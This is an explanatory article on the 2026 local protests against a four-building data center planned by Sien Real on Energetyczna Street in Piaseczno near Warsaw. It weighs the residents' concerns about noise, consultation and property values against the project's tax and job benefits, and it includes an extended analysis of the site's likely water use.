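# The 2026 protests against the Piaseczno data center

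## The project, the site and the protests so far

Piaseczno is a town just south of Warsaw and the seat of a municipality (in Polish *gmina*, the lowest tier of local government) that also includes the neighboring village of Józefosław. A dispute began in 2026 over a building site on Energetyczna Street, on the boundary between the town and the village, and was still going on at the end of November. Sien Real, a company in the group of the Polish builder Budimex, is developing a four-building data center there that will store and process data for others day and night. Many nearby residents want it built elsewhere. They worry about their water supply, their sleep and pollution, and they are angry that they learned of the project only when work on the site was about to start. Their initiative is called Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno, "Stop the Piaseczno Server Farm".

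### What a data center does

Microsoft's *Ożarów Mazowiecki datacenter project updates*, a page about the company's campus west of Warsaw, says people use data centers when they open an app on a phone, join a virtual meeting or save photos to the cloud. Hospitals, schools and public offices also depend on them. Artificial intelligence has added to the demand. WP Finanse's *"Sprawa się rypła". Nie chcą fabryki XXI w. Awantura pod Warszawą* (2026) explains that data centers are called "factories of the 21st century" because companies train large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in them.

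The computers, called servers, stand in long rows of racks. The power they draw, excluding cooling and lighting, is called the IT load. It is measured in megawatts and is the usual measure of a data center's size. Servers do no mechanical work, so the electricity they use turns into heat. Rzeczpospolita's *Opór wobec centrów danych. Coraz więcej Polaków mówi „nie”* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that almost every watt does so. A data center with an IT load of 10 megawatts therefore gives off about as much heat as 5,000 two-kilowatt fan heaters running constantly.

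A data center can remove that heat with dry coolers or evaporative cooling. Dry coolers are outdoor units in which fans blow air over pipes to cool the liquid inside. They don't evaporate any water, but they need a great many fans. Evaporative cooling carries the heat away in water vapor, which uses less electricity but more water. The choice matters a good deal to neighbors because it affects both the noise they hear and the demand on the water mains.

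The data center needs constant power and cooling. Customers use the servers at all hours, and the halls would overheat quickly if the cooling stopped while the servers kept running. Operators therefore install diesel backup generators, which take over when the grid fails. Staff also run the generators at regular intervals to test them.

Most of Poland's data center industry is in Warsaw. The city had 28 facilities, 17 operators and 159 megawatts of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, with another 156 megawatts planned, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Data center projects near Warsaw raise concerns among residents* (2026). The average facility therefore has less than six megawatts. (The press also cites a count of 45 facilities, which includes the surrounding area.) Newer projects are much larger. The American developer Hillwood plans a 126-megawatt site near Warsaw, equal to nearly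 four fifths of the city's current capacity. Because Warsaw's grid has little spare capacity, developers have begun to look outside the city, including at suburbs like Piaseczno.

### The plot on Energetyczna Street

The site once belonged to Unitra-Polkolor, a state combine that made picture tubes for color televisions. Property Forum's *How do data centres consume energy?* lists available energy and access to the fiber-optic network as the main criteria for choosing a data center's location, and notes the advantage of places that already have power infrastructure. This advantage may have drawn Sien Real to the former factory site, but that is only a reasonable guess.

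*Napięcie w Piasecznie. Dlaczego centra danych powstają właśnie tu?* (Sawka, 2026), a report for the weekly Polityka, describes families who left the noise of Warsaw for Piaseczno and Józefosław because they wanted quiet and a garden. Energetyczna Street has an industrial past but also has houses along it, and much of the dispute is over which of these should determine what gets built there now.

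The plot measures 45,305 square meters, or about 4.5 hectares, according to *Data Center Planned Near Warsaw, Poland, Sparks Local Protests* (Oladimeji, 2026), a short report for the trade site Baxtel. The headline of Sawka's article compares the plot's area to that of Kraków's main market square. Residents told Rzeczpospolita that the data center would have three storeys.

Protesters often cite 35 meters as the distance to the nearest home. Anna Rzewnicka, one of the organizers, gives that figure in Super Express' *Ludziom pod Warszawą zabraknie wody przez wielką serwerownię?* (2026). Magdalena Potocka, who started Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno, was more exact when she told WP Finanse that the nearest house is about 35 meters from the boundary of the site. The buildings and their cooling equipment may be a good deal further from the house, so any estimate of noise has to use the distance to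 the equipment.

Sien Real had not disclosed the data center's computing capacity when Oladimeji wrote in August, and at the end of September residents were still asking how much power the complex would really have. The company also has not said who will operate the servers. Without a known operator, it is hard to say what the servers would be used for, and protesters who call it an "AI" data center are inferring its use from the general AI boom.

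### Who owns Sien Real

The press describes the developer, Sien Real, in two ways. Oladimeji and *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*, an article on a telecoms site, both call it a joint venture between Budimex and Ferrovial, a Spanish infrastructure company. The two texts share a sentence word for word and probably draw on a common original, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Polish papers don't mention Ferrovial. Rzeczpospolita describes Sien Real as "from the Budimex Group", and WP Finanse names the Budimex group as a shareholder.

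These statements can all be true. A company can have two owners and still belong to the group of the one that controls it, and calling Budimex a shareholder does not rule out a second. The two parents are also linked, since Ferrovial has long been the largest shareholder in Budimex. The descriptions don't show how the shares in Sien Real are divided or whether Ferrovial holds any directly, but the companies' annual reports or the Polish court register would. In practice, Budimex represents the project in public. Its spokesperson, Marcin Graczyk, responded to the first objections with assurances that the design would limit water use, noise and dust.

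### From the felled trees to the fence

Oladimeji dates the planning approval to 2024. Residents of Energetyczna Street saw the first signs of the project later. Grzegorz Rudowski, a 60-year-old resident who later helped organize the protests, told Sawka that workers first cut down the large trees, and that this should have been a warning. He assumed a water intake was coming and stopped worrying for a while.

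A man walking a dog near the site gave WP Finanse a similar but angrier account. He said a station that would end the area's water problems was supposed to be built there, and that the mayor had publicly promised it three years before. Neither account proves that the municipality had ever planned such a station for this plot. But they help explain why the felling caused so little alarm and why, after the discovery that followed, some residents felt that a new water supply had been swapped for a large consumer of water.

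The fence and a board with details of the investment went up in August 2026, and according to Rzewnicka, work began immediately afterwards. Sawka describes neighbors going from house to house with questions nobody could answer, until someone found the documentation on the municipal office's website. According to WP Finanse, residents learned of the project from the board on the fence. Different people probably found out in different ways. Wojciech, 62, told Super Express that a leaflet from the contractor arrived only after work had started. Renata, 61, who lives about 300 meters further away, did not receive one. The municipality says it had published the notices in the public information bulletin, the official website where Polish authorities must post such notices, under a description that did not use the words "data center".

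National media covered the matter within days. On 11 August, Money.pl's *Pod Warszawą budują centrum danych. Mieszkańcy* (2026) reported that preparations for construction had started on the border of Piaseczno and Józefosław. It also reported that the water utility had told the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza that the data center might use up to 286 cubic meters of water a day. By 14 August, when Oladimeji's summary appeared in English, residents had petitioned for a review of the water network's capacity.

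The same summary says that construction will begin in 2027, although residents had been watching excavators at the site since August 2026. Sawka says the work will end in 2029. All three dates are probably right and refer to different stages. Money.pl described the work that started in the summer of 2026 as preparation of the ground. Construction of the buildings would follow from 2027, and the whole complex would be finished in 2029. Sien Real may also have changed its schedule since the trade press first reported it.

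### The September protest and the public meeting

The first large demonstration took place on Wednesday, 16 September. Kasprzak (2026), in *Centrum danych w Piasecznie. Mieszkańcy protestują*, an article for the left-wing magazine Krytyka Polityczna, records placards reading "AI won't pay your bills" and "Artificial intelligence, real exploitation". The headline contrasts the voice of people with the hum of machines.

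Rzewnicka described a narrower aim, telling Super Express that the protest was against this location, not against technology. She also complained that the municipality had communicated badly and that the process had been far from transparent. Her comments and the placards together suggest that some protesters came because of a fence 35 meters from a house, and others because of concerns about artificial intelligence and who profits from it. Kasprzak also found residents who defend the investment.

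Much of the resentment was directed at the town hall. Renata said people had asked several times for a meeting with the mayor, who had found no time. Wojciech, the neighbor who had received the late leaflet, said politicians are friendly before elections and voters stop mattering afterwards. In the days after the demonstration, the protesters were raising money online for legal help and gathering signatures to have a deputy mayor dismissed, and residents of Piaseczno and Józefosław had appealed to Prime Minister Donald Tusk, Rzeczpospolita reported on 21 September.

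The same article lists protests over data centers in Nowa Wieś, Kajetany and Reguły, all in the region around Warsaw, and others that summer further south, in Bielsko-Biała and near Bełchatów. After residents protested in Reguły, the investor made a preliminary commitment to move the buildings away from the houses. People in Piaseczno thus had a recent example of pressure changing a layout, although the plans in Reguły may have been at an earlier stage.

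The meeting that residents had been asking for took place on 28 or 29 September. Super Express' *„Do dymisji!” Gorąco na spotkaniu w sprawie data center pod Piasecznem* (2026) dates it to "Monday, 29 September", but the 29th was a Tuesday. Representatives of the investor and the municipality faced a full room. The company had prepared a presentation going through the project piece by piece, but the audience did not want it, and people called out for the microphone. The presenters tried to carry on for about an hour, then gave up and let the residents speak.

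The rest of the meeting went better for the company than the opening had. Residents asked specific, often technical questions about how much water the complex would use, what would happen to the rainwater and how loud the equipment would be. The investor's representatives answered directly, and something of a conversation developed. Municipal officials fared worse. When they said they had followed the legal procedure and published the information in the bulletin, residents replied that in that case the officials had failed, and there were shouts of "Resign!". Super Express reported that residents seemed to resent their local government more than the company. Two months later, Sawka similarly wrote that residents were angriest about having found out too late, and that they blamed the authorities for this.

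Around this time, the municipality posted a statement on its website inviting people to read about the investment "in connection with media publications", and Sien Real published a rebuttal of what it regarded as myths about the project. According to WP Finanse, the effort to explain the project did not fully work, and Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno said the rebuttal had raised more doubts than it removed.

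### October and after

WP Finanse wrote on 4 November that feelings in the town had been boiling "for many weeks", so the dispute evidently continued after the meeting. It remains unconfirmed whether residents held a separate street demonstration in October.

The dispute widened during the autumn. Rzewnicka had already mentioned in September that another data center was planned nearby. Interia Biznes' *W Polsce są plany na budowę kolejnych centrów danych* names two projects that the people of Piaseczno and Józefosław were protesting against, Sien and LF1. Super Express' *Kolejne data center pod Warszawą. Mieszkańcy nic nie wiedzieli* then reported that another data center had been in preparation in the same municipality, again without the neighbors' knowledge, and that a planned road would run onto their land. This may have been a third project, or LF1 under another description. Warsaw Business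 Journal also refers to Sien Real "projects", while the other accounts describe one complex of four buildings.

On 6 November, opponents of data centers held a national demonstration outside parliament in Warsaw. Super Express' *Protest przed Sejmem. Nie chcą gigantycznych serwerowni obok domów* describes residents, trade unionists and environmentalists who wanted a halt to new projects.

Opinion on Energetyczna Street had split over whether further protest was worthwhile. In September the protesters told Super Express they would fight to the end. In November a woman from a nearby apartment block told WP Finanse that nobody could stop the project now and that protesting was like talking to a wall. Sawka's report of 30 November leans towards her view, treating the construction as inevitable.

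## The case against the data center and the case for it

Some of the protesters' demands go further than others. The name Stop Serwerowni Piaseczno is a call for cancellation. Anna Rzewnicka, who says she objects to the location and not the technology, is in effect asking Sien Real to build somewhere else. Residents have also made requests that could be met without relocating the project, such as a review of the water network's capacity and a figure for the power the complex will draw. The petition to dismiss a deputy mayor would not by itself change the project.

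Changing the layout would be a compromise, and residents of Reguły have obtained a preliminary promise of such a change. The Piaseczno plot has less room for this. If the plot were a square, its sides would be about 213 meters long, and no point on it would be more than about 106 meters from the boundary. Sien Real could still put the loudest equipment on the side furthest from the houses, or put a building in between to block the noise, but it couldn't move the equipment very far away.

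### The protesters' case

The nearest house is about 35 meters from the edge of the site, and the people in it could live for decades beside machines that run constantly. Rzewnicka told Super Express that the noise worries residents more because another data center is planned nearby. Her point is fair, because an authority that assesses each project separately may find each acceptable even though people living between them would hear both.

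Residents also told the newspaper that once the complex is built, it will be too late and they will be left to deal with it alone. Changes are easier before construction, when a developer can move a cooling unit on a drawing. Afterwards, the neighbors would have to show that the operator was breaking a limit and then wait for an authority to act, while the operator had customers who expected uninterrupted service.

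The neighbors on Energetyczna Street also don't know who will use the servers or how large the operation will be. People who live next to a school or a hospital put up with traffic, but they know who benefits from the place. In October an anonymous user posted ten questions for the developer on the link-sharing site Wykop, under the heading *Centrum danych w Piasecznie Sien Real*. In the first, the user asked for the total power of the grid connection and the yearly electricity use, and why the company had not disclosed the IT load. An anonymous post is weak evidence of what the neighborhood thinks, but people at the public meeting two weeks earlier had also asked about the power.

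The residents' suspicion that they would carry the burden for a large foreign company has some basis. In *Rynek usług Data Center*, a market presentation for the consultancy Audytel, Bernatek (2025) expects demand for new space in Poland to come mainly from generative AI and the regional needs of Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and less from domestic customers. He also names Budimex as a newcomer planning "hyperscale" facilities, which are very large and suit such companies. He does not mention Piaseczno. A cloud company's customers in the region would include Polish firms and households, but if Sien Real finds a tenant of this kind, most of the benefit will go to people who live far from Energetyczna Street.

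Distrust of the town hall makes these concerns worse. Residents can't measure a diesel engine's exhaust or check a water contract themselves, so they depend on public bodies to do it. Many of them now believe that the municipality kept quiet about the project, and news that another data center was being prepared there added to their distrust. Iwona Omelańczuk, a resident of Piaseczno, told Sawka that an investment like this calls for some public consultation and that there had been none. National law offers residents little reassurance either. In *Hiperskalowe centra danych*, an article for the magazine of the Polish Information Processing Society, Starkowski (2025) argues that Poland urgently needs clear rules on where data centers may be built and on what terms. He expects the lack of such rules to become a nightmare for both investors and residents. People in Reguły told him that vaguely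 worded local plans, the by-laws that determine what may be built on a piece of land, favor the investor.

The placards against AI are part of a wider argument about electricity bills, working conditions and who controls the technology. Rzeczpospolita spoke to Maya Ozbayoglu, an activist with PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. She wants an international agreement committing countries to develop AI safely, and a public debate in Poland about the government's plan for an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing center with European Union backing. The gigafactory is a separate project from the Piaseczno data center, but someone who shares her view has a reason to oppose data centers anywhere, so moving this one to an empty field would not satisfy them.

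It is not known whether the Piaseczno servers will run AI. The same halls can hold a bank's records, a shop's website or the chips that train a language model. The power supplied to each rack would be a useful clue, because AI racks usually draw much more than ordinary ones. Bernatek gives 140 kilowatts as the highest figure for a single rack in new Polish facilities, while ordinary racks often draw less than ten. Until Sien Real or its tenant publishes this kind of detail, the protesters can reasonably argue only that the site might serve AI.

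### The case for building it

The supporters' best argument is the site. Sien Real is building on the grounds of a former picture-tube factory rather than on a field or in a wood, although Kasprzak lists the destruction of greenery among the residents' worries. An industrial plot next to Warsaw is also unlikely to stay empty. If the data center went elsewhere, the owner would probably look for another business use, such as a logistics warehouse.

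Relocation would also burden someone. Residents elsewhere around Warsaw are protesting too, and any other plot with suitable connections may also have houses nearby. Sawka's report opens with the dry remark that people don't object to data centers in principle, as long as the centers aren't next to their own homes and don't use their water or electricity. This is a little unfair to the people living 35 meters from the Piaseczno site. Preferring a site with no houses that close is a reasonable planning principle, and people can support it without wanting to push the problem onto another village.

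Piaseczno already has a data center run by T-Mobile. On its page *Piaseczno*, the company describes the facility as the largest of its four in the Warsaw area, with 3,600 square meters of space and engineers on duty around the clock. Supporters can cite it as proof that a town can live with such a building, but it is a limited precedent. Sien Real's plot is more than twelve times the size of T-Mobile's space, and what neighbors hear depends on the cooling equipment and their distance from it.

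#### How strong is the demand?

Data centers are in demand around Warsaw. Developers plan to add 156 megawatts, which would almost double the city's capacity. *Pod Warszawą powstanie centrum danych AI nawet za 1 mld EUR* (Berłowski, 2026), an article in the business daily Puls Biznesu, reports that Switch Datacenters plans an AI data center worth up to one billion euros in Mory, near Ożarów, and wants it ready within two years. Berłowski writes that developers are in a hurry because they see a limited window for such investments. Capacity is already tight in the older European markets.

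Warsaw Business Journal does not say whether the 156 planned megawatts include Hillwood's 126-megawatt site. If they do, Hillwood accounts for most of the planned capacity, and all other projects total only 30 megawatts. Bernatek's figures for Poland as a whole show that at the end of 2024, customers were using 83,000 square meters of commercial data center space and another 36,200 stood unused, while companies were building 55,000 more. Some of the unused space may be too old or too weakly powered for what customers now want, but there was no general shortage. Bernatek adds that the largest cloud companies find Poland much less attractive than Scandinavia because of the price and supply of electricity and the risks of Poland's location.

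There is a good commercial case for building data centers near Warsaw, but a weaker case that one has to be on this plot. Sien Real presumably thinks it can find a tenant, though the rest of the country would lose little if that tenant went to Mory instead.

#### Is it a better neighbor than a warehouse?

According to Warsaw Business Journal, developers say that a modern data center can disturb a neighborhood less than a warehouse does. They are probably right about traffic. Microsoft (2025), in a brochure about its Polish data centers, says that they get occasional deliveries rather than the constant stream of trucks at a logistics warehouse, and that about 50 people typically work in each building, in shifts spread over the whole day. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because servers stay in place for years, while a warehouse exists to move goods in and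 out. Four buildings with 50 workers each would mean 200 people coming and going over 24 hours. This weakens the residents' argument that the data center will increase traffic, though the years of construction will certainly bring trucks.

A data center would make noise all night because some of its cooling fans have to keep running, whereas trucks at a warehouse are loud only as they pass, and a municipality can restrict them at night. Microsoft lists ventilation and cooling equipment and backup generators among the main sources of noise at its own sites, and it deals with the noise by setting buildings back from the boundary. On a 4.5-hectare site, Sien Real can do this only to a degree. Whether the neighbors would be better off with a warehouse therefore depends on whether they mind daytime trucks more than a hum at night.

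The same developers say that closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its liquid, keeps water use low. This is true of some designs but not of the whole industry, since Microsoft cools its Polish sites by evaporation on warm days.

#### The company, the town hall and the defenders

Sien Real's own case rests on assurances about water use, noise and dust from Budimex's spokesperson, Marcin Graczyk. These are the right subjects, but an assurance is useful to neighbors only if it includes a number and someone other than the company can enforce it. A promise to limit noise could mean staying just within the legal limit or well below it.

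Super Express reported that the municipality, led by Mayor Daniel Putkiewicz, mostly defended its procedure at the September meeting. That defense answers the charge of secrecy, but it does not explain why a data center would be good for Piaseczno. Officials who believe it would be good have left most of that explanation to the company.

Some residents also defend the project. A commenter under the Wykop post, who may not live near Piaseczno, argued for it by remarking that people would later complain about Europe's decline and the lack of investment in Poland. The point deserves an answer from anyone who uses cloud services and wants Poland to have a technology industry. If every suburb refuses, the servers will be built in another country, which will also get whatever tax revenue and jobs come with them.

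### Would homes lose value?

Residents told Rzeczpospolita that the noise, traffic and size of the complex would make their houses worth less. The newspaper cites no estimate or study to support this. The fear is plausible, but comparing the prices of houses near data centers with those further away is not enough to test it, because developers choose industrial land, where homes may already have been cheaper, and growing suburbs with good infrastructure, where homes may be more expensive. A good study would follow the prices of similar houses, near and far, from before the announcement until after the opening. Most people in Piaseczno heard of the project only in August 2026, so there have been few sales to study.

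Economists who compare similar homes on louder and quieter streets have commonly found that each extra decibel of road noise lowers the price by around half a percent. At that rate, a house worth 1.5 million złoty would lose roughly 2.5 percent of its value, or 37,500 złoty, if the data center made its surroundings five decibels louder. If the fans were inaudible over the existing background, the loss from noise would be close to zero. The rate for traffic may not apply well to a data center, since some people find a steady hum harder to ignore than passing cars.

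Buyers also consider more than noise. The view of a three-storey server hall may put some of them off, and so may uncertainty. Anyone who has to sell before 2029 will be showing a house beside a building site, unable to say how loud the finished complex will be. The owners closest to the fence can therefore reasonably claim that they stand to lose money, perhaps more now than after the opening. A noticeable fall in prices across Józefosław is much less likely, because noise fades with distance and most of the village is not next to the site.

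### What the municipality would earn

A company that owns a building in Poland pays property tax to the municipality, based mainly on floor area. Each council sets its own rates below a national ceiling. For 2026 the ceiling is 35.53 złoty a year per square meter of usable floor area in buildings used for business, and 1.45 złoty per square meter of business land.

The reported figures include the plot's area but not the floor area, so any estimate needs an assumption about how much of the plot the buildings cover. The table below is based on three storeys, the height residents describe, and Poland's maximum rates. It counts the whole floor area as usable and adds about 66,000 złoty for the land.

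| Share of the plot under buildings | Floor area | Property tax per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27,000 m² | 1.0 million złoty |
| 40% | 54,000 m² | 2.0 million złoty |
| 60% | 82,000 m² | 3.0 million złoty |

The middle estimate comes to a little over 20 złoty a year for each of the municipality's roughly 90,000 residents. That is enough to maintain some roads or run a small public service, but it would not transform the budget. The true figure could be lower if Piaseczno's rates are below the ceiling. It could be higher if some of the outdoor installations fall under a separate tax on certain non-building structures, which is up to 2 percent of their value.

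Because the property tax depends on floor area, a hall full of AI chips worth billions brings in as much as a hall of the same size full of furniture. A data center can still bring in more than a warehouse on the same plot because it can have several floors. A single-storey warehouse covering 40 percent of the plot would pay at most about 0.7 million złoty a year, roughly a third as much as the data center. Flats would pay hardly any property tax, at no more than 1.25 złoty per square meter, but the municipality would receive a share of their residents' income tax.

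The revenue would go to the whole municipality, while the noise and the view would affect a few streets. The council is not obliged to spend the money there. Sien Real could offer benefits directly to the immediate neighbors, as other companies do for the areas around their sites. Microsoft, for example, says its local programs trained 1,588 people around Warsaw in a single year. Graczyk's assurances were about keeping the nuisance down and did not include such benefits.

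### Jobs

Data centers employ few people for their size. Microsoft's operating sites in the Warsaw area had about 60 employees in total in 2025. The company also says that 50 people work in a typical building. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 60 excludes guards, maintenance firms and other contractors. Based on these figures, the Piaseczno data center might provide anywhere from a few dozen to about 200 permanent jobs. The upper estimate is based on 50 people in each of Sien Real's four buildings, which may well be smaller than Microsoft's.

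Construction needs more workers for a shorter time. Microsoft estimates that a new facility creates about 350 construction jobs and takes 2.2 million hours of work. That is around 6,300 hours per job, or a little over three years of full-time work. Sien Real expects its project to take about as long, although it may differ in size. Budimex is one of the country's largest builders and can bring in crews and subcontractors from elsewhere, so the number of jobs on the site is a poor guide to how many would go to local people.

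Employment is a weak reason for a Warsaw suburb to want a data center. A data center would provide some steady work for electricians, security guards and technicians, but an ordinary office building or factory on 4.5 hectares would probably employ more people. Piaseczno is also within commuting distance of the largest job market in Poland.

### Would electricity bills rise?

The placard reading "AI won't pay your bills" refers to a financial concern that extends beyond the neighborhood. Rzeczpospolita cites a report that electricity bills in Ireland rose by 1.4 billion euros, partly because of growing consumption by the country's more than 80 data centers. Ireland is an extreme case, since data centers use about a fifth of its electricity.

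Poland is nowhere near that. If all 159 megawatts of Warsaw's capacity ran at full load all year, the servers would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours, around 0.8 percent of Poland's annual consumption of some 173 terawatt-hours. A single site with an IT load of 100 megawatts, far above the average for Warsaw, would use about half a percent. Cooling would add to both figures. An increase of this size would have little effect on a household's bill in Piaseczno. The protesters have a stronger argument if they mean all the new projects together, or the local grid. Where grid capacity is already short, any capacity reserved for one large customer is unavailable to others until the grid company builds more.

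### Where the two sides part

Money matters less to this dispute than either side suggests, and a larger tax payment would change few of the September protesters' minds. The municipality would gain a modest sum and a few jobs, and some homes near the fence might lose part of their value.

The two sides disagree more deeply about water. The water utility has given a maximum of 286 cubic meters a day, while residents told Money.pl that there are already shortages. The design could be economical for a data center, as the company says, and still add more load than the pipes can carry on a hot evening, as the neighbors say.

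Sien Real needs to show that noise from the complex will stay within the legal limits at the nearest homes. Residents want it to be quiet enough to sleep with a window open, which is a stricter standard. The company regards the backup generators as emergency equipment, but residents are concerned about the regular test runs, the exhaust and the stored fuel.

Consent is the hardest of these issues to settle. The town hall says it did what the law requires and residents say they did not know about the data center, and both can be true. Sien Real could buy quieter fans and use less water, but its neighbors would still believe that nobody had asked them about the project.

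## How much water it would take and whether the network can supply it

Much of the argument about water concerns a figure of 286 cubic meters a day, which comes from the local water and sewage utility, Przedsiębiorstwo Wodociągowo-Kanalizacyjne Piaseczno. The figure may alarm people who already complain about low water pressure, but Budimex's spokesperson promises a design that limits water use. The concern and the promise could both be justified, depending on what the figure means.

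### Where the number comes from

The utility gave the figure of 286 cubic meters a day to Gazeta Wyborcza, and Money.pl repeated it in August, writing that the data center "may use up to" that much. A few days later Oladimeji compared the expected consumption to that of a housing development for up to 3,000 people. *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears* credits the same comparison to the local press. Somebody probably got the 3,000 by dividing the utility's figure by average household use per person, rather than making a separate estimate. Divided among 3,000 people, 286 cubic meters is 95 liters each, about what a person in Poland uses at home in a day.

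The words "up to" don't make clear what kind of maximum 286 cubic meters is. If it is the demand on the hottest day of the year, the data center could use far less on an ordinary day. If it is a contractual limit, actual use may never reach it. It could also be an average for a fully occupied site, in which case use would be higher on hot days, but "up to" would be an odd way to describe an average.

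The 286 figure most likely refers to demand on the hottest day, though nothing in the press confirms it. A developer applying to a Polish water utility for a connection normally declares its expected demand, and engineers then check whether the pipes can handle the busiest day. So the figure probably began as Sien Real's own estimate, which the utility passed on. It looks like a designer's sum of several separate uses, since a negotiated limit would more likely be a round number such as 300.

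If so, opponents did not inflate the figure. The developer may have inflated it slightly, because it is easier to reserve plenty of water at the start than to ask for more after the pipes are laid.

The utility's figure should cover all the water the site takes from its mains, including water for toilets and cleaning, but not any rainwater the site collects, which the utility can't measure. Oladimeji reports that the supply will come from the local network, so the data center would be using drinking water. Money.pl's *Gorąco wokół gigainwestycji pod Warszawą. Chcą wyjaśnień od ratusza* (2026) reports that elsewhere in the Warsaw area, the association Miasto Jest Nasze ("The City Is Ours") opposes using water from the Vistula for commercial data centers. River water would reduce the demand on Piaseczno's drinking water, but the town is several kilometers from the Vistula, and a pipeline for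 one customer would be expensive.

### How much is 286 cubic meters?

A draw of 286 cubic meters a day averages about 3.3 liters a second, roughly the flow of ten garden hoses. If the data center took that much every day, it would use about 104,000 cubic meters a year, which is the upper limit. Actual use would be lower if the maximum applies only to hot days.

The comparison with 3,000 people is fair for the daily total but not for the pattern of use. Households use most of their water in the morning and evening. A housing estate of that size might draw twice its average flow at the evening peak, or 6.6 liters a second, while a data center with steady demand would still draw 3.3. But a data center that needs water only on hot afternoons would draw much more than 3.3 liters a second, when gardens also need watering.

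The data center would put less load on the sewers than 3,000 new residents would, because most household water drains to the sewage works, while water that evaporates in a cooling system does not.

### How the heat leaves the building

Inside the halls, heat passes from the chips to a liquid. In ordinary server rooms, fans blow air across the chips and then over pipes filled with cool water. In many AI systems, the liquid runs through metal plates pressed against the chips. Pumps push the warmed liquid out of the hall, a cooling unit removes the heat, and the liquid returns. Engineers call this a closed loop because the same liquid circulates for years. After the first fill, it needs only small top-ups for leaks and maintenance.

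The developers' claim in Warsaw Business Journal that closed-loop cooling saves water is true only if the outdoor part of the system also uses little water. A closed loop can pass its heat to dry air or to a tower that evaporates thousands of liters an hour, and the developers could accurately call either system "closed-loop".

#### Dry coolers

Dry coolers work as long as the outdoor air is cooler than the liquid in their pipes. This is true most of the time in Warsaw, where the average annual temperature is just under 9 °C.

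On hot afternoons, dry coolers may not be enough, because air at 35 °C cannot cool a liquid to 25 °C. The operator can then switch on a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. Its compressor raises the heat to a higher temperature, perhaps 50 °C, so it can flow into even very warm air. This uses a lot of electricity but no water. Some AI servers accept liquid at 40 °C or more, and dry coolers can serve those in a heat wave without a chiller.

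#### Evaporative cooling

In a cooling tower, water trickles down through a stream of air and part of it evaporates. Evaporating one liter carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. The minerals stay behind, so the operator has to drain some of the remaining water before they build up and form scale. With the drained water included, the total is often around two liters per kilowatt-hour of heat.

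Microsoft's Polish sites use a different version, which the company calls direct evaporative cooling. These systems draw outdoor air through wet pads and straight into the server halls. When the outdoor air is cool enough, the operator can leave the pads dry.

#### Mixed systems

An operator can also put wet pads or sprays in front of dry coolers. The system runs dry for most of the year, and on hot days the controls turn on the water, which evaporates and cools the incoming air before it reaches the pipes. This water never touches the liquid in the loop. At 35 °C and 30 percent humidity, good pads can cool the air to about 25 °C.

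This kind of system can use almost no water for eleven months and then a great deal for a few days, so the neighbors would learn little from a low annual total about its effect on the mains during a heat wave.

### What would need 286 cubic meters a day?

If the Piaseczno loop is closed and the cooling outside is dry, the figure is hard to explain. Rough estimates of the other uses come to much less:

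| Use | Assumption | Cubic meters a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people, 50 liters each | 10 |
| Moistening dry air | 20,000 m³ of fresh air an hour, 5 grams of water per kilogram | 3 |
| Watering plants | One hectare, 5 millimeters | 50 |
| Topping up the loop | 1,000 m³ of liquid, 5 percent lost a year | 0.1 |

Together they come to about 63 cubic meters, less than a quarter of the utility's number. Even this total overstates the need, because the halls need extra moisture mainly in winter, the plants need watering in summer, and rainwater could be used for the plants. Filling the loop would take a lot of water, but only once. At 286 cubic meters a day, a 1,000-cubic-meter loop would be full in three and a half days.

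The most likely explanation for the rest is that the design uses wet pads to cool the air on hot days. While the pads are wet, it might use about one liter of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat, assuming that evaporation cools the air by 10 °C and the pipes then warm it by 15 °C. A data center with an IT load of 50 megawatts would use 50 cubic meters an hour and reach 286 cubic meters in a little under six hours, about the length of a hot afternoon. At 20 megawatts, it would take just over 14 hours.

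Using 286 cubic meters of water a day would be enough for full evaporative cooling around the clock only if the data center were small. That much water removes about 8 megawatts of heat if all of it evaporates, and less if the operator drains some. The Piaseczno data center almost certainly produces more heat than that, because Oladimeji's summary of the environmental documents lists 49 backup generators with a combined capacity of around 118 megawatts. Even if part of that capacity is spare, the IT load is probably in the tens of megawatts.

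The data center could also use as little water as the company suggests, and the 286 cubic meters could be an allowance that nobody intends to use. Sien Real has not named an operator, and a developer without a tenant may reserve enough water for several cooling designs and later build the one that needs the least. Or the utility may have quoted a figure from an early design that the company has since changed.

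### How it compares with other data centers

The usual measure of a data center's water use is the number of liters it consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. A flow of 286 cubic meters a day is 11,917 liters an hour. Computers with an IT load of one megawatt use 1,000 kilowatt-hours in that time. The result is therefore 11.9 divided by the IT load in megawatts:

| Assumed IT load | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Share of the heat that this much water could remove |
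|---|---|---|
| 8 MW | 1.5 | All of it |
| 20 MW | 0.60 | About 40% |
| 50 MW | 0.24 | About 16% |

These results assume that the data center uses the maximum every day and that its computers run at full load. The last column also assumes that all the water evaporates.

Large operators report figures in the same range. Amazon's cloud business reported 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour for 2024, and Microsoft reported 0.30 for its 2024 financial year. Both are averages across many sites and all seasons. At 50 megawatts, the Piaseczno data center would fall between these two averages even if it used 286 cubic meters every day of the year. At 20 megawatts, the same daily volume would be twice Microsoft's average per kilowatt-hour, which would be poor for a new building in a cool climate.

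At the high end, PurePC's *Wieże wyparne czy suche chłodnice?* (2026) reports that one-gigawatt AI data centers may use up to 38 million liters of water a day. That is about 1.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to what removing all the heat by evaporation would require. At that rate, a site of only 7.5 megawatts would use 286 cubic meters a day.

The yearly figure could be much lower than the table suggests. Suppose a 50-megawatt site used 286 cubic meters on each of 30 hot days and 20 cubic meters on each of the remaining days. It would use about 15,000 cubic meters a year (about 0.03 liters per kilowatt-hour) instead of 104,000. Sien Real could then truthfully describe the data center as one of the more economical in Europe, but on each hot day the utility would still have to supply enough extra water for 3,000 people.

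### Can the utility produce enough?

If each of the municipality's roughly 90,000 residents uses 95 liters a day at home, household use totals about 8,600 cubic meters a day, and the data center's maximum would add 3.3 percent. The utility also supplies businesses and loses water to leaks, so the data center's share of its total output would probably be lower. An increase of this size is noticeable but ordinary for a growing suburb.

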